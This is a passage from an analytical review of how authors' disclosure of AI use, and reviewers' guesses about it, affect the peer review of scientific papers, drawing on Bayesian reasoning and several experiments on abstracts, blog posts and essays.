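Bohren and colleagues describe another test, which is to give people more evidence of the same kind. Suppose τ² is 1, and an AI label lowers a paper's score by 0.8 points when σ² is 1 and by 0.5 points when σ² is 0.25. If reviewers believe that AI papers are worse on average, the label should lower the score by half of that believed gap in the first case and a fifth in the second. The difference between a half and a fifth is 0.3, and the label's effect also fell by 0.3 points, so the believed gap must be one point. That belief accounts for 0.5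 of the 0.8 points and 0.2 of the 0.5. The remaining 0.3 points don't depend on how much evidence reviewers have, so they reflect dislike. A second independent review would suit this test better than the paper's code, because reviewers may think they can learn more from code about an AI's work than about a human's.

Counting AI use against a paper is bias when reviewers are judging the paper's quality, but it may not be when a committee is deciding whom to hire. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) discuss a comparison with chess. Using a computer in chess is cheating because the game exists to test unaided reasoning, whereas science exists to produce knowledge. They accept this argument only in part, because universities also use papers to predict what a researcher will do next. If a hiring committee cannot tell what the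 human contributed, a good paper is weaker evidence of that person's ability. This gives the committee a reason to ask about AI use, but it doesn't justify a journal thinking less of the paper.

### Reasons to consider the source

The most obvious reason for a lower opinion of AI work is the base rate, meaning how common bad work is among papers of a given kind. In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2026) reviews audits of Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, which put its rate of false alarms at roughly 1 in 10,000 or lower. In an earlier post, *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Hullman imagines a conference where 40 per cent of authors do their own thinking and much of their own writing, 40 per cent leave most of the thinking and writing to an AI, and 20 per cent have their own ideas but let an AI write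 them up. Pangram flags almost everything from the last two groups and almost nothing from the first, so two-thirds of flagged papers come from authors who left most of the thinking to an AI.

If wrongly rejecting a paper is twice as bad as wrongly letting one through, an editor should reject when the chance that the paper is bad exceeds two-thirds. In Hullman's imaginary conference, the chance is exactly two-thirds. Moving 5 per cent of authors from the first group to the third lowers it to 62 per cent, and rejecting on the flag alone is no longer justified. Hullman warns that the percentages are made up. The model also treats every paper by an author who left the thinking to an AI as unacceptable, and leaves out anything an editor might learn from reading the paper. It is therefore a reasonable guide to handling unread papers, but a poor one for rating papers after reading them. Whether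 real AI papers are worse on average is a factual question that depends partly on how many of the weak submissions LLMs helped to write.

Good prose has also become weaker evidence of good research. Writing a clear paper used to take effort, and authors who made that effort had often taken care over the research too. According to Castellacci and colleagues, a study by Kusumegi and others of 2.1 million preprints found that LLMs had reversed the link between complex language and quality, so that more complex manuscripts now tended to be weaker.

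This can justify treating AI papers differently even if they are just as good on average. Suppose both groups average 5 with τ² = 1, but σ² is 0.25 for human papers and 1 for AI papers because polished text makes quality harder to judge. A paper that makes an impression of 7 should then get an estimate of 6.6 if a human wrote it and 6 if an AI did. For an impression of 3, the estimates should be 3.4 for the human paper and 4 for the AI one. As Onuchic explains, these differences cancel out across each group, so the average rating should be the same. But acceptance rates should differ, because a journal that accepts papers with an estimate of at least 6 will take about 13 per cent of the human papers and 8 per cent of the AI papers. A selective journal therefore has a reason to be stricter with AI papers until it can judge both equally accurately.

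Another argument is about who answers for the claims. Hullman and Siddiq's *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026) is a public statement for reviewers who decline to review papers whose prose seems mostly AI-generated. Its premise is that reviewers normally assume authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them. Reviewers have less reason to assume this when the prose is heavily AI-generated, and expert time is scarce.

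Signatories of the Commitment refuse to review AI papers but don't rate them lower. The Commitment also states that AI-written text alone should not decide whether a journal accepts a manuscript. Reviewers are volunteers and may spend their time as they like. But if the most careful experts decline, AI papers may go to less careful ones, whose larger σ² makes a bigger discount reasonable. Hullman accepts that peer review could become much noisier for a while and thinks the risk is worth taking.

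It is reasonable to care about accountability, because someone has to respond when a reader finds an error. But AI-written prose is only indirect evidence that nobody will, since authors can carefully check text they did not write, and people who write their own papers may still ignore questions about them. The theoretical computer science conference STOC now requires a video in which an author explains the paper, which is much better evidence than the style of the prose. The Commitment itself says that long-term solutions should not rely on reviewers guessing.

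The chairs of the position paper track at the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) add that AI-written submissions shift the work of checking from authors to reviewers. They required papers to be substantially human-written, rejected 178 submissions for breaking the rule and requested evidence about another 123. The rejections enforced a rule that authors knew about, so they are not evidence of how good the papers were. To appeal, authors had to supply a version history showing that the ideas were there before the AI edited the text. This seems sensible, because authors can usually document what they did with far less effort than reviewers would need to reconstruct it.

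*Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, 2026) proposes that editors reject badly written AI papers for their prose, without mentioning AI. Munger, who edits a journal, guesses that sending a paper out for review takes an editor 20 times as long as rejecting it at once. In principle, editors would be judging the text, with no penalty for its source. In practice, an editor who dislikes AI could reject a paper because its style is recognisably AI's and call the prose bad, and nobody could tell that this was the reason. The policy would also let through well-written papers with bad science, which are the harder problem.

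### Checking instead of marking down

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, argue that lowering a paper's rating because of its AI-use statement alone is a bias. In their experiment, some AI reviewers gave papers lower ratings when only that statement had changed. They accept that a reviewer may have reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran, but argue that the reviewer should then look more closely at the evidence, code and data. They ask whether a reviewer should rate a paper lower because a master's student collected the data or a postdoc ran the analysis.

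By the Bayesian benchmark this goes too far. Two identical manuscripts can have different expected quality, because a manuscript does not reveal everything about how the research was done. A reviewer who learned that a beginner had collected the data would also have some reason for doubt. Such facts can be informative even though double-blind review hides them, since it can be good policy to ignore weak evidence that people tend to misuse.

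Leysen and colleagues are right about what to do when checking is possible. In the example of the journal that accepts papers at 6, human papers average 6, AI papers average 5, and τ² = σ² = 1. An impression of 6.5 leads to an estimate of 6.25 for a human paper and 5.75 for an AI paper, so the journal accepts only the human one. If the reviewer runs the code, which cuts σ² to 0.25, the label no longer affects the decision, whether the impression stays at 6.5 or falls to 5.5. At 6.5, the estimates become 6.4 and 6.2, and the journal accepts both papers. At 5.5, they are 5.6 and 5.4, and it rejects both.

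But checking only the AI papers would create a new bias. Suppose a fifth of AI papers and a fifth of human papers contain a serious error, and reviewers catch half of these errors by reading and nine-tenths by running the code. If they run the code only for AI papers, they will find errors in 18 per cent of the AI papers and 10 per cent of the human ones. They may then conclude that AI papers are nearly twice as likely to be wrong. Hullman suggests that conferences and journals run such checks themselves, including checking whether the main results can be reproduced from the data and code. If they did this for every paper, the comparison would be fair and reviewers would not have to do the checks.

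Until then, many reviewers will see an AI-use statement but have no time to check anything. It is defensible for them to rate the work slightly lower if they have good evidence of a gap in quality between AI and human work, but few do. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* notes that reviewers get no guidance on how to interpret these statements.

Even an accurate discount on AI work can do harm by changing what authors do. Leysen and colleagues point out that it gives authors a reason to understate the AI's role. It may also give them less reason to check the work. Onuchic describes a model by the economists Coate and Loury in which workers decide whether to invest in training that employers cannot observe directly. If employers expect one group to be untrained, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the employers' expectation comes true. Similarly, authors who expect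 reviewers to mark down AI work whether or not it was verified would have less reason to verify it. The work would then really be worse, and the reviewers' accurate discount would be part of the cause.

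## Scientific texts judged with and without an AI label

Authors may fear a *disclosure penalty*, researchers' term for a lower rating of a work or its author caused by a statement that the author used AI. Some experiments on scientific writing have found this penalty and others have not. The experiments differed in who the judges were and what the label said, and all of them used short texts or descriptions rather than full papers.

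### Abstracts and readers trained in machine learning

For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 readers with training in machine learning. A recruitment firm supplied 53 of them, all of whom had submitted or reviewed a machine learning paper in the past five years. The other 16 worked at the same large technology company as the experimenters and did not have to meet that condition. About four in five of the readers had a doctorate or were working towards one.

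The texts came from 150 peer-reviewed papers published before ChatGPT's release, so people had almost certainly written the original abstracts. An LLM made two more versions of each abstract, one by rewriting the original and one by summarising the paper without seeing the original. Each reader rated three abstracts, one of each kind. Readers were randomly assigned either to be told the true source of each abstract (36 readers) or to guess it (33 readers).

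Readers gave their level of agreement with 18 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. Six of these made up a measure of trust, including whether the abstract was trustworthy and whether the reader trusted the research behind it. The estimated averages for trust were:

| Abstract | Readers guessed the source | Readers knew the source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.379 | 0.776 | +0.397 |
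| LLM-edited | 0.283 | 0.831 | +0.548 |
| LLM-generated | 0.514 | 0.544 | +0.030 |

Readers who knew the source trusted every version more. They also rated every version higher for clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness, so all fifteen comparisons point the same way. (They are not fifteen independent results, because the same people gave all the ratings.)

For abstracts that the LLM wrote alone, though, estimated trust rose by only 0.03 points with disclosure, from 0.514 to 0.544. Akpinar and colleagues write that readers went from neutral to positive trust even for these abstracts. This looks like a change because only the second estimate is significantly above zero. The published tests compare each average with zero, and none tests whether disclosure changed it.

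The same numbers are compatible with a penalty for AI. Knowing the source added 0.397 points of trust for human abstracts and 0.030 for generated ones. If a label has the same effect on any text, the label "human-written" added about 0.37 points more than the label "LLM-generated". The generated abstracts also gained least on the other four measures. With about 35 readers in each group, this estimate is very imprecise, but it shows that readers could prefer knowing that an AI wrote something to being left in doubt, and still prefer to learn that a human wrote it. The first preference matters to an author deciding whether to disclose AI authorship, and the second to an author whose paper competes with human-written ones.

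Akpinar and colleagues think disclosure raised the ratings because readers who don't know the source look for signs of AI and pay less attention to the science. The written comments give this some support. Readers who had to guess the source often remarked on whether a text sounded human, while those who knew it were more likely to complain about missing numbers. Those who had to guess identified 35 of 98 abstracts correctly, barely more than the third expected by chance, and took 20 of the 33 generated abstracts for purely human work.

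However, the experimenters had asked this group to guess. By their second abstract at the latest, these readers knew the question was coming and had good reason to look for signs of AI. Reviewers in an ordinary blind evaluation are not asked to guess. So the experiment may show that guessing lowers ratings, and not that disclosure raises them above what readers would give without thinking about AI.

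Readers may also have been less suspicious than the article suggests. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated how likely it was that an LLM had helped with each abstract, and the averages were between 1.30 and 1.79. The article describes these averages as above the midpoint, but the midpoint is 2.

Akpinar and colleagues also suggest that machine learning researchers see disclosure as good professional conduct and reward it. They put 39 per cent of the readers in a group that strongly favours disclosure, based on answers to questions about LLMs. This could explain why the LLM-edited abstracts gained the most, but not why the human-written abstracts gained nearly as much, since their authors had no AI use to disclose.

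Readers then saw all three versions of each paper's abstract side by side and chose one. Those who knew the sources picked the LLM-edited version 55 per cent of the time, and those who did not know had no clear favourite. The text itself therefore had little effect, and the label "LLM-edited" seems to have attracted readers. This is a limited form of algorithm appreciation, because the label also told them that a human had written the original.

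The LLM was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that the experimenters chose partly because other researchers can run it on ordinary hardware. It is far weaker than the models scientists use in 2026. Some readers complained that the generated abstracts had too much jargon and too few results, and the label may have drawn attention to these faults. Disclosure might therefore raise ratings of generated abstracts more with a current model, though nobody has repeated the experiment with one.

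### Authors who saw labels and reviewers who did not

In the experiment by Hazra and colleagues, people edited human-written or AI-generated abstracts. The experiment also had reviewers, who never learned where an abstract came from. It therefore does not test how a source label affects reviewers, although it is sometimes cited alongside studies that do.

Its materials were better than Akpinar's in one respect, because the AI abstracts came from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4o wrote them from extracts of 45 computer science papers published in 2024. Each of the 297 editors (called "authors" in the article) revised three abstracts for an imaginary conference. One of the three was then picked at random, and the editor's $15 fee doubled if the reviewers accepted it. The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each revised abstract with the published original on a scale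 from 0 to 100, and a score above 50 counted as a vote to accept. Three reviewers judged each abstract, and the majority decided.

| Starting text | Author not told the source | Author told the source |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 73.0% accepted | 73.6% accepted |
| AI-generated | 70.6% accepted | 77.3% accepted |

Blind reviewers accepted abstracts that began as AI text about as often as those that began as human text. The rise in acceptance from 70.6 to 77.3 per cent could be due to chance (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that disclosure changed how much authors edited, and that more editing made acceptance more likely. But authors who knew that an AI had written the text changed less of it, an average of 210 characters compared with 245. Less editing would have lowered acceptance, so if the rise is real, the edits must have been better.

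The reviewers could also earn $8 for scoring close to the median of the three reviewers. This encouraged care but also rewarded them for predicting what others would think, so reviewers with unusual taste in prose had a reason not to let it affect their scores.

The labels affected how much authors edited. When authors didn't know that a human had written the abstract, they changed 310 characters on average, and when they did know, they changed 248. The drop for AI abstracts was 35 characters and not statistically significant. Hazra and colleagues conclude that disclosure mainly discourages people from changing a human's words, which would resemble the human favouritism that Zhang and Gosline found in advertising. But this experiment can't distinguish between the two drops, 62 and 35 characters, because the difference of 27 has a standard error of about 40, going by the published standard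 deviations. The experiment does show fairly well that an AI label did not make people rewrite more heavily, as they might have done if they had distrusted the text.

A possible third experiment on academic writing, Fiedler and Döpke's *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?* (2025), used excerpts from German theses, but accounts of its findings differ. According to Hazra and colleagues, evaluators favoured texts labelled as human-written even when the label was false, which would be a clear label effect. According to Akpinar and colleagues, experts and detection software did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI text, which fits the title better. The experiment could have found both, but because the accounts differ so much, it is safer not to count it as evidence of a label effect.

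### Research blogs in eleven countries

*Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) used the full 2 × 2 design of true and false labels. The researchers recruited 366 people through the mailing lists and social media accounts of the International Food Policy Research Institute in eleven African and Asian countries. Over 80 per cent had at least a master's degree and about 40 per cent worked in research institutes. Most used research in their jobs, so they were better informed than a lay sample but not necessarily peer reviewers.

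Each person read one blog post, written by either the institute's researchers or GPT-4, about a paper on food systems. Before reading, people saw a statement that a team of researchers had written the post, or that a team had used AI to generate its content and structure. The AI statement added that the authors had reviewed the text and edited it as needed, and that they took full responsibility for it. People then rated the post from 0 to 4 on ten qualities, such as the title, the tone and the clarity of the recommendations.

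Human-written posts labelled as human scored highest, followed by AI-written posts labelled as AI. AI-written posts labelled as human scored lowest, about 5 to 6 per cent below human-written posts with the same label. This gap disappeared when readers saw the true label on AI-written posts. Labelling human-written posts as AI made no significant difference.

The interaction is therefore positive, the opposite sign from the invented example at the start, where the AI label hurt the AI text more. It is also uncertain, because the main results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, with roughly 90 people in each of the four groups. Two alternative measures of quality gave somewhat stronger results.

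Keenan and colleagues attribute the pattern to ambiguity. They argue that readers can't tell how much effort went into a polished post, and that an honest label removes the doubt. But the readers who gave the lowest ratings were clearly told that researchers had written the post, so they could only have been in doubt if they didn't believe it. Perhaps some recognised GPT-4's style and felt misled.

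The pattern was stronger among people who had never used AI. Compared with human posts labelled as human, they rated both AI posts labelled as human and human posts labelled as AI about 0.5 points lower. They rated AI posts labelled as AI only about 0.1 points lower, which is about 0.9 points higher than the sum of the two penalties would predict. The AI label therefore lowered ratings of human posts by about 0.5 points and raised ratings of AI posts by about 0.4, and these opposite effects nearly cancel in the average. But there were only about 35 such people in each group, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

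Neither the true source nor the label detectably changed how likely people said they were to share the post, reread it or look up the studies it cited. A small difference in rated quality may therefore have little effect on what readers do, although these were stated intentions, not observed behaviour.

The article's list of which groups saw which statement would mean that every label was true. But its design table and analysis both require half the labels to be false, so the list is probably wrong.

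### Students and general samples

The largest penalty for an AI label comes from a study of mainly students. Matveev and Matveeva (2026), in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*, gave 183 Russian-speaking volunteers the same AI-written passage about superconductors. A third saw no label, a third saw a line at the end saying that the article was AI-generated, and the rest saw a line that also said "human-edited". On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 5.6 without a label, 4.1 with the AI label and 5.4 with the label that mentioned human editing. Willingness to use or share the information followed the same pattern.

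The drop of 1.5 points is nearly one and a half standard deviations, a larger penalty than the meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* predicts for almost any new study. Every participant read the same passage of about 280 words, so something about that text could have enlarged the effect. The students could also do little to check claims about superconductors, which justifies giving the label more weight under the Bayesian benchmark.

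Students understood the passage about equally well under all three labels, scoring between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5 on a quiz. But the statistics reported for the quiz cannot be right. The degrees of freedom in one table, which depend on group size, would require at least 208 participants, more than the study had. The main comparison for trust fits the published averages and sample size, so it may be unaffected.

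An AI label can lower trust in a text without changing how closely people read it. In *How Learners Detect Revision Occasions in Texts Labeled as Peer-Written or AI-Generated*, Radtke, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked 152 learners to revise the same text, labeled as written by either a fellow learner or an AI. Learners noticed slightly fewer surface problems under the AI label, but the difference was not significant, and problems of meaning showed no notable difference. If anything, this is evidence against the idea that an AI label makes readers look harder for faults. Experts may respond differently, since they know which faults to look for.

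Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, asked 402 people to consider a scientist who delegates parts of a project to either a PhD student or an LLM. People found delegating to the LLM less acceptable, by 0.78 standard deviations, and had less trust in a scientist who did so to oversee future projects.

This experiment measured expectations, because nobody in it judged a piece of scientific work. Some of those expectations may have been sensible in 2023, when an LLM was a poor substitute for a PhD student in analysing data. Supervisors also give students work partly to train them, a benefit that delegating to software lacks. People could therefore find the LLM less acceptable without thinking that it would do the work badly.

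### Why the results differ

The table leaves out Fiedler and Döpke and lists Hazra and colleagues' authors and reviewers separately.

| Experiment | Judges | Material | What judges learned about the source | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akpinar and colleagues | 69 readers trained in machine learning | Abstracts by humans, an LLM or both | The truth, or nothing and a request to guess | Higher ratings with disclosure; almost no gain in trust for LLM-generated text |
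| Hazra and colleagues, authors | 297 people with a computer science background, mostly students | Abstracts by humans or GPT-4o | The truth, or nothing | Fewer edits to human text; no clear change for AI text |
| Hazra and colleagues, reviewers | 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students | The edited abstracts | Nothing | No label to test |
| Keenan and colleagues | 366 users and producers of research | Blog posts by researchers or GPT-4 | Human, or AI with human review; half false | AI label helped AI posts; no clear change for human posts |
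| Matveev and Matveeva | 183 volunteers, mainly students | One AI-written passage | Nothing, AI, or AI with human editing | Much lower trust for AI alone; no clear change with human editing |
| Radtke and colleagues | 152 learners | One text to revise | Peer or AI | No clear change |
| Niszczota and Conway | 402 people | Description of a research project | Work delegated to a PhD student or an LLM | Lower acceptability and trust for the LLM |

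Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the labels said about human involvement. In Matveev and Matveeva's experiment, adding "human-edited" to the label, with nothing else changed, removed nearly all of the penalty. Keenan and colleagues' statement, which also promised human review and responsibility, caused no clear penalty. In Akpinar's experiment, the label that mentioned both a human and an LLM was the most popular. A reader who sees only "AI-generated" may reasonably suspect that nobody checked the text. If so, part of the apparent dislike of AI is concern about missing supervision, which an author can address with a sentence saying that someone checked the text, if that is true.

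The experiments also compared the AI label with different baselines. Matveev and Matveeva used no label, Keenan and colleagues used a true or false human label, and Akpinar and colleagues had readers guess the authorship. Having to guess probably lowers ratings, so disclosure seems to raise them by comparison. Readers who see no label may assume a human author, which would make disclosure seem to lower ratings. One experiment can therefore find higher ratings after disclosure and another lower ratings, and both results can be true of the same readers.

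The penalty was large among students and hard to find among people with research experience, but these experiments don't establish that experts mind AI less than students do. None of them gave both groups the same texts and labels, and the students in the superconductor experiment also saw the bluntest label. Akpinar's readers came from a field that builds LLMs, and all of them had used one, so the effect of expertise cannot be separated from that of attitudes to AI. Historians or mathematicians might react quite differently.

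A label saying that an AI wrote a short research text and that people checked it probably lowers educated readers' ratings only a little on average. A label that mentions only the AI probably lowers them more, though a drop as large as the one among the Russian-speaking students is unlikely to be typical.

### No test yet with full papers

None of this establishes how reviewers respond to an AI-use statement in a full paper. In November 2026, Leysen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether the statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. They tested this only on AI reviewers.

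It is hard to predict from experiments with abstracts how an AI label would affect judgments of full papers. An abstract takes a minute or two to read and contains little that a reader can check. A full paper contains methods, results and often code, so a reviewer who reads it carefully should need the label less. But an AI-use statement may reveal that an AI planned the experiments or interpreted the results, rather than just that an LLM polished the abstract. That could make a reviewer doubt the findings themselves.

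Reviewers also rarely face a choice between "human" and "AI". Leysen and colleagues read the statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, and none reported using no AI. They sorted 159 of the papers by the largest role AI had played. In 61 it had helped only with tasks such as language, translation or literature search, and in 24 it had done research work largely on its own. In a field like this, it is useful to know how much a rating falls as the AI's role grows, but most of the experiments above use only a human label, an AI label and perhaps something in between.

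A conference could test how AI-use statements affect reviewers' scores without deceiving anyone. It would tell reviewers in advance that it may hide some of these statements. It would then show the authors' true statement to a randomly chosen half of each paper's reviewers and hide it from the rest. This satisfies both of the WSDM chairs' rules, because nobody reads a false statement and every paper gets the same mix of reviewers. It also avoids the need to estimate a paper's quality, the main statistical weakness of the WSDM experiment, because both sets of scores are for the same papers.

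A large conference would have enough papers to detect even a small penalty. If one reviewer of each paper sees the statement and another does not, and their scores have a correlation of 0.38, as at WSDM, about 240 papers would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a penalty of 0.2 standard deviations. About 970 would be needed for a penalty of 0.1. The AI conference AAAI fully reviewed 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. Even if only the 15 per cent or so of papers with the most extensive AI use were of interest, a conference of that size would have about 3,400 of them.

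## Reviewers who guess that AI wrote a paper

Even when a conference hides AI-use statements from its reviewers, they can still guess. A reviewer may find the prose too smooth, decide that an AI wrote it and rate the paper with that in mind. The evaluation is then no longer blind, because the reviewer has in effect labelled the paper. Unlike a label that an experimenter assigns regardless of the text, this one depends on the text, and nobody else knows what the reviewer guessed or whether the guess was right.

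### How often experts guess right

*Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually realistic test at a 2023 conference on judgement and decision making. The researchers had permission to use the abstracts of 305 authors, but their final analysis covers only 225 of these. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, wrote another 20. Each of the 217 reviewers knew that one of their four abstracts came from an AI, but not which one.

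On a scale from 0 to 10, reviewers rated the AI abstracts 4.15 points higher than the human ones for likelihood of being AI-generated, and 2.79 points lower for research quality. GPT-4, answering the same questions, rated the two kinds of abstract nearly the same on both scales. GPTZero, a program built to detect AI text, distinguished them better than the human reviewers did.

The AI abstracts described studies that had never taken place. ChatGPT had received only the name of a subfield and a request for hypotheses, methods and analyses, so a reviewer with no opinion about AI could rightly have found the abstracts thin. The 2.79 points therefore combine the effect of the text itself with any penalty reviewers added because they suspected AI had written it.

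In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs each write new abstracts for 15 published urology studies, based on the body of each paper. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these and the original abstracts, 60 in all, and judged whether a human or an AI had written each one. The percentages below exclude 14 "unsure" answers out of 480 judgements.

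| Who wrote the abstract | How often urologists said "AI" | Average quality rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 37.6% | 3.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 3.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 3.21 |

Overall, the urologists were right 52.6 per cent of the time. Someone who answered "AI" to everything would have been right 75 per cent of the time, because three-quarters of the abstracts came from AI.

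Hack and colleagues emphasise that the urologists recognised human abstracts more often than AI ones (62.4 per cent against 49.3). That difference mostly reflects a readiness to answer "human". A better measure of skill is how much more often they answered "AI" for AI abstracts than for human ones. They did so for 49.3 per cent of AI abstracts and 37.6 per cent of human ones. The gap of 12 percentage points suggests a slight ability to tell them apart, but it almost disappears for Claude's abstracts.

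Confidence did not indicate accuracy either. When urologists rated their confidence at 4 out of 5, they were right half the time. They also agreed about which abstracts AI had written no more than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was −0.009, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance agreement). If three such reviewers independently read a human-written abstract, there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of them will think AI wrote it. The chance is probably lower in ordinary peer review, where reviewers do not have to guess whether AI wrote a paper.

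AI text can look more human than human text. In *The great AI witch hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed abstracts to 17 people who review for leading conferences in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Each reviewer saw three versions of two abstracts: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini, and a version Gemini generated using the paper's introduction and conclusion as a guide. On a scale from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI), the originals averaged 4.4, the paraphrases 2.7 and the generated versions 5.1. The difference between originals and paraphrases was not quite significant in a direct comparison (p = 0.06) but was significant in a regression.

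Average ratings of the abstracts' accuracy, reliability, honesty, clarity and persuasiveness did not differ significantly between the three versions. This is weak evidence against a penalty, because Hadan and colleagues planned the sample to detect only a large effect, of 0.8 standard deviations. They also accepted only reviewers who had already encountered or suspected undisclosed AI use, and such people may be more suspicious than most.

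Experts have sometimes done far better. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023), eight experts identified the source correctly in 224 of 240 judgements. But in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* (2024), eight experienced spine specialists attributed 48 per cent of the AI abstracts and 44 per cent of the human ones to AI. Both experiments used early chatbots, so improvements in the models cannot fully explain the difference. The field, the instructions to the chatbot and the choice of human abstracts probably matter too. Comparing texts side by side may also help. In *Artificial intelligence generated editorials in radiology*, six editors classified 58 per cent of editorials correctly when they saw them one at a time and 70 per cent when they saw them in pairs,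 but reviewers seldom have a human version of the same paper for comparison.

### What reviewers take for signs of AI

The urologists mostly said that they suspected an abstract when it seemed generic or lacked concrete clinical detail. But the abstracts they suspected most, those written by GPT-5.5, contained about 66 numbers each, roughly twice as many as the human ones. Hack and colleagues suggest that including so many numbers may itself have seemed mechanical.

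In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) studied 11,882 cases in which Wikipedia editors had tagged text as AI-generated, and surveyed 74 students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, while the editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people often suspect AI when a text seems wrong for its setting, such as an enthusiastic encyclopaedia article or a student's essay without feeling. Three editors placed about 70 per cent of the tags, so the Wikipedia evidence reflects the views of a few committed people more than those of editors in general. The idea still fits peer review, where a reviewer might suspect AI because a newcomer does not know the field's habits.

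People may also find signs of AI because they have been asked to guess whether AI wrote a text, as some of Akpinar and colleagues' readers were. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026) didn't mention AI to their raters. They told 21 researchers only that the study was about how the wording of titles affects readers, and asked them to compare the titles of 50 medical articles from 2000 with alternatives by GPT-4. The researchers preferred the AI title 61.8 per cent of the time. Two of the raters have the same initials and cities as two of the study's authors, who would have known its purpose, but the preference was too widespread to depend on them. A title gives a reader little to be suspicious of, so the result may not extend to longer texts.

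### Believed source and true source

If reviewers guess badly, their beliefs about who wrote a text can affect their judgments very differently from who actually wrote it. An essay contest that the medical journal *Stroke* ran in 2024 shows this difference. Silva, Khera and colleagues (2024), in *Reviewer Experience Detecting and Judging Human Versus Artificial Intelligence Content*, report that 38 members of the journal's editorial board read 34 essays on controversies in stroke care, 22 by humans and 12 by LLMs, without knowing who wrote them. The reviewers identified the type of author correctly half the time.

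Reviewers gave the AI and human essays mostly similar ratings, and rated the AI essays higher on composition. But they were less likely to name an essay the best on its topic if they thought an AI had written it. Google's Bard won the most "best in topic" choices of any LLM, according to the newsletter Scalene (2024). Reviewers who were biased against AI authorship could still choose an AI's essay because they did not know which essays AI had written.

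The link between suspicion and lower ratings is only a correlation, because reviewers' suspicions depend on what they read, whereas an experimenter assigns labels at random. A vague paper may get a low rating for being vague and also make the reviewer suspect AI, without either judgement influencing the other. A reviewer may also dislike a paper first and suspect AI as a result. And some reviewers may both rate papers more harshly and suspect AI more readily than others do.

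Suppose, for example, that humans wrote all 100 papers in a sample, 20 of them vague and 80 clear. Reviewers give every vague paper a 4 and every clear one a 6, regardless of who or what they think wrote it. They suspect AI in half of the vague papers and a tenth of the clear ones. The 18 suspected papers then average 4.9 and the other 82 average 5.8. The 0.9-point gap looks like a penalty for suspected AI authorship, but suspicion did not lower any rating.

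In the *Stroke* contest, Silva and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to attribute an essay to AI if they found it persuasive, after adjusting for other features of the essays and their authors. Each step up in persuasiveness multiplied the odds of an AI attribution by 1.53. Disliking an essay therefore does not obviously explain suspecting it, which makes a real penalty for suspected AI authorship somewhat more plausible. However, reviewers could have found an essay persuasive and still disliked something else about it.

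Comparing two reviewers of the same paper, one who suspects AI wrote it and one who doesn't, would remove the differences between papers but not those between reviewers. It also wouldn't show whether the suspicion or the low opinion came first. Asking reviewers for their suspicions after they rate the paper has a similar weakness, because a reviewer who has just given a low score may look for a reason to justify it, such as AI authorship.

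### People whom reviewers wrongly suspect

Who an author seems to be can affect whether readers suspect AI use, so wrong guesses may harm some authors more than if they fell at random. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed online participants press releases attributed to fictional freelance writers with different names and photographs. They found some evidence that participants suspected men of using AI more than women, and writers with East Asian names and faces more than white writers. Because the freelancers were fictional, these differences cannot reflect anything they had done.

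Participants gave lower marks to writing they suspected involved AI, and were less willing to hire its author. Once Kadoma and colleagues controlled for suspicion, they found no further disadvantage for any group. A group that attracts more suspicion could therefore be at a disadvantage even if people treat all suspected writers alike. But the participants were not experts, and the link between suspicion and lower marks has the same weakness as in the *Stroke* contest.

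Double-blind review hides authors' names, but not English that sounds foreign or translated. The firmest evidence that such English is mistaken for AI writing concerns detection software. Morgenstern and colleagues cite a test of 14 detection programs by Weber-Wulff and others, in which accuracy was 96 per cent on human-written text and 76 per cent on human-written text that a machine had translated into English. *Before You Judge Someone's Work*, a review of detectors for neurologists, mentions a study in which detectors misclassified more than half of the essays by non-native writers. Unlike the essays, the translated texts are a borderline case, because a machine did choose their English words.

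Newer programs such as Pangram seem to raise far fewer false alarms. But a reviewer who checks a hunch about a non-native author with an old, free detector may mistake a false alarm for independent confirmation. None of these experiments tested whether expert reviewers wrongly suspect non-native scientists more often when names are hidden. This is plausible and would be easy to test with papers from before ChatGPT.

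### Ratings of conference papers with detected LLM text

Guessing experiments use short texts and few reviewers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examines full papers, using more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Its main results come from ICLR in 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes reviews of rejected papers.

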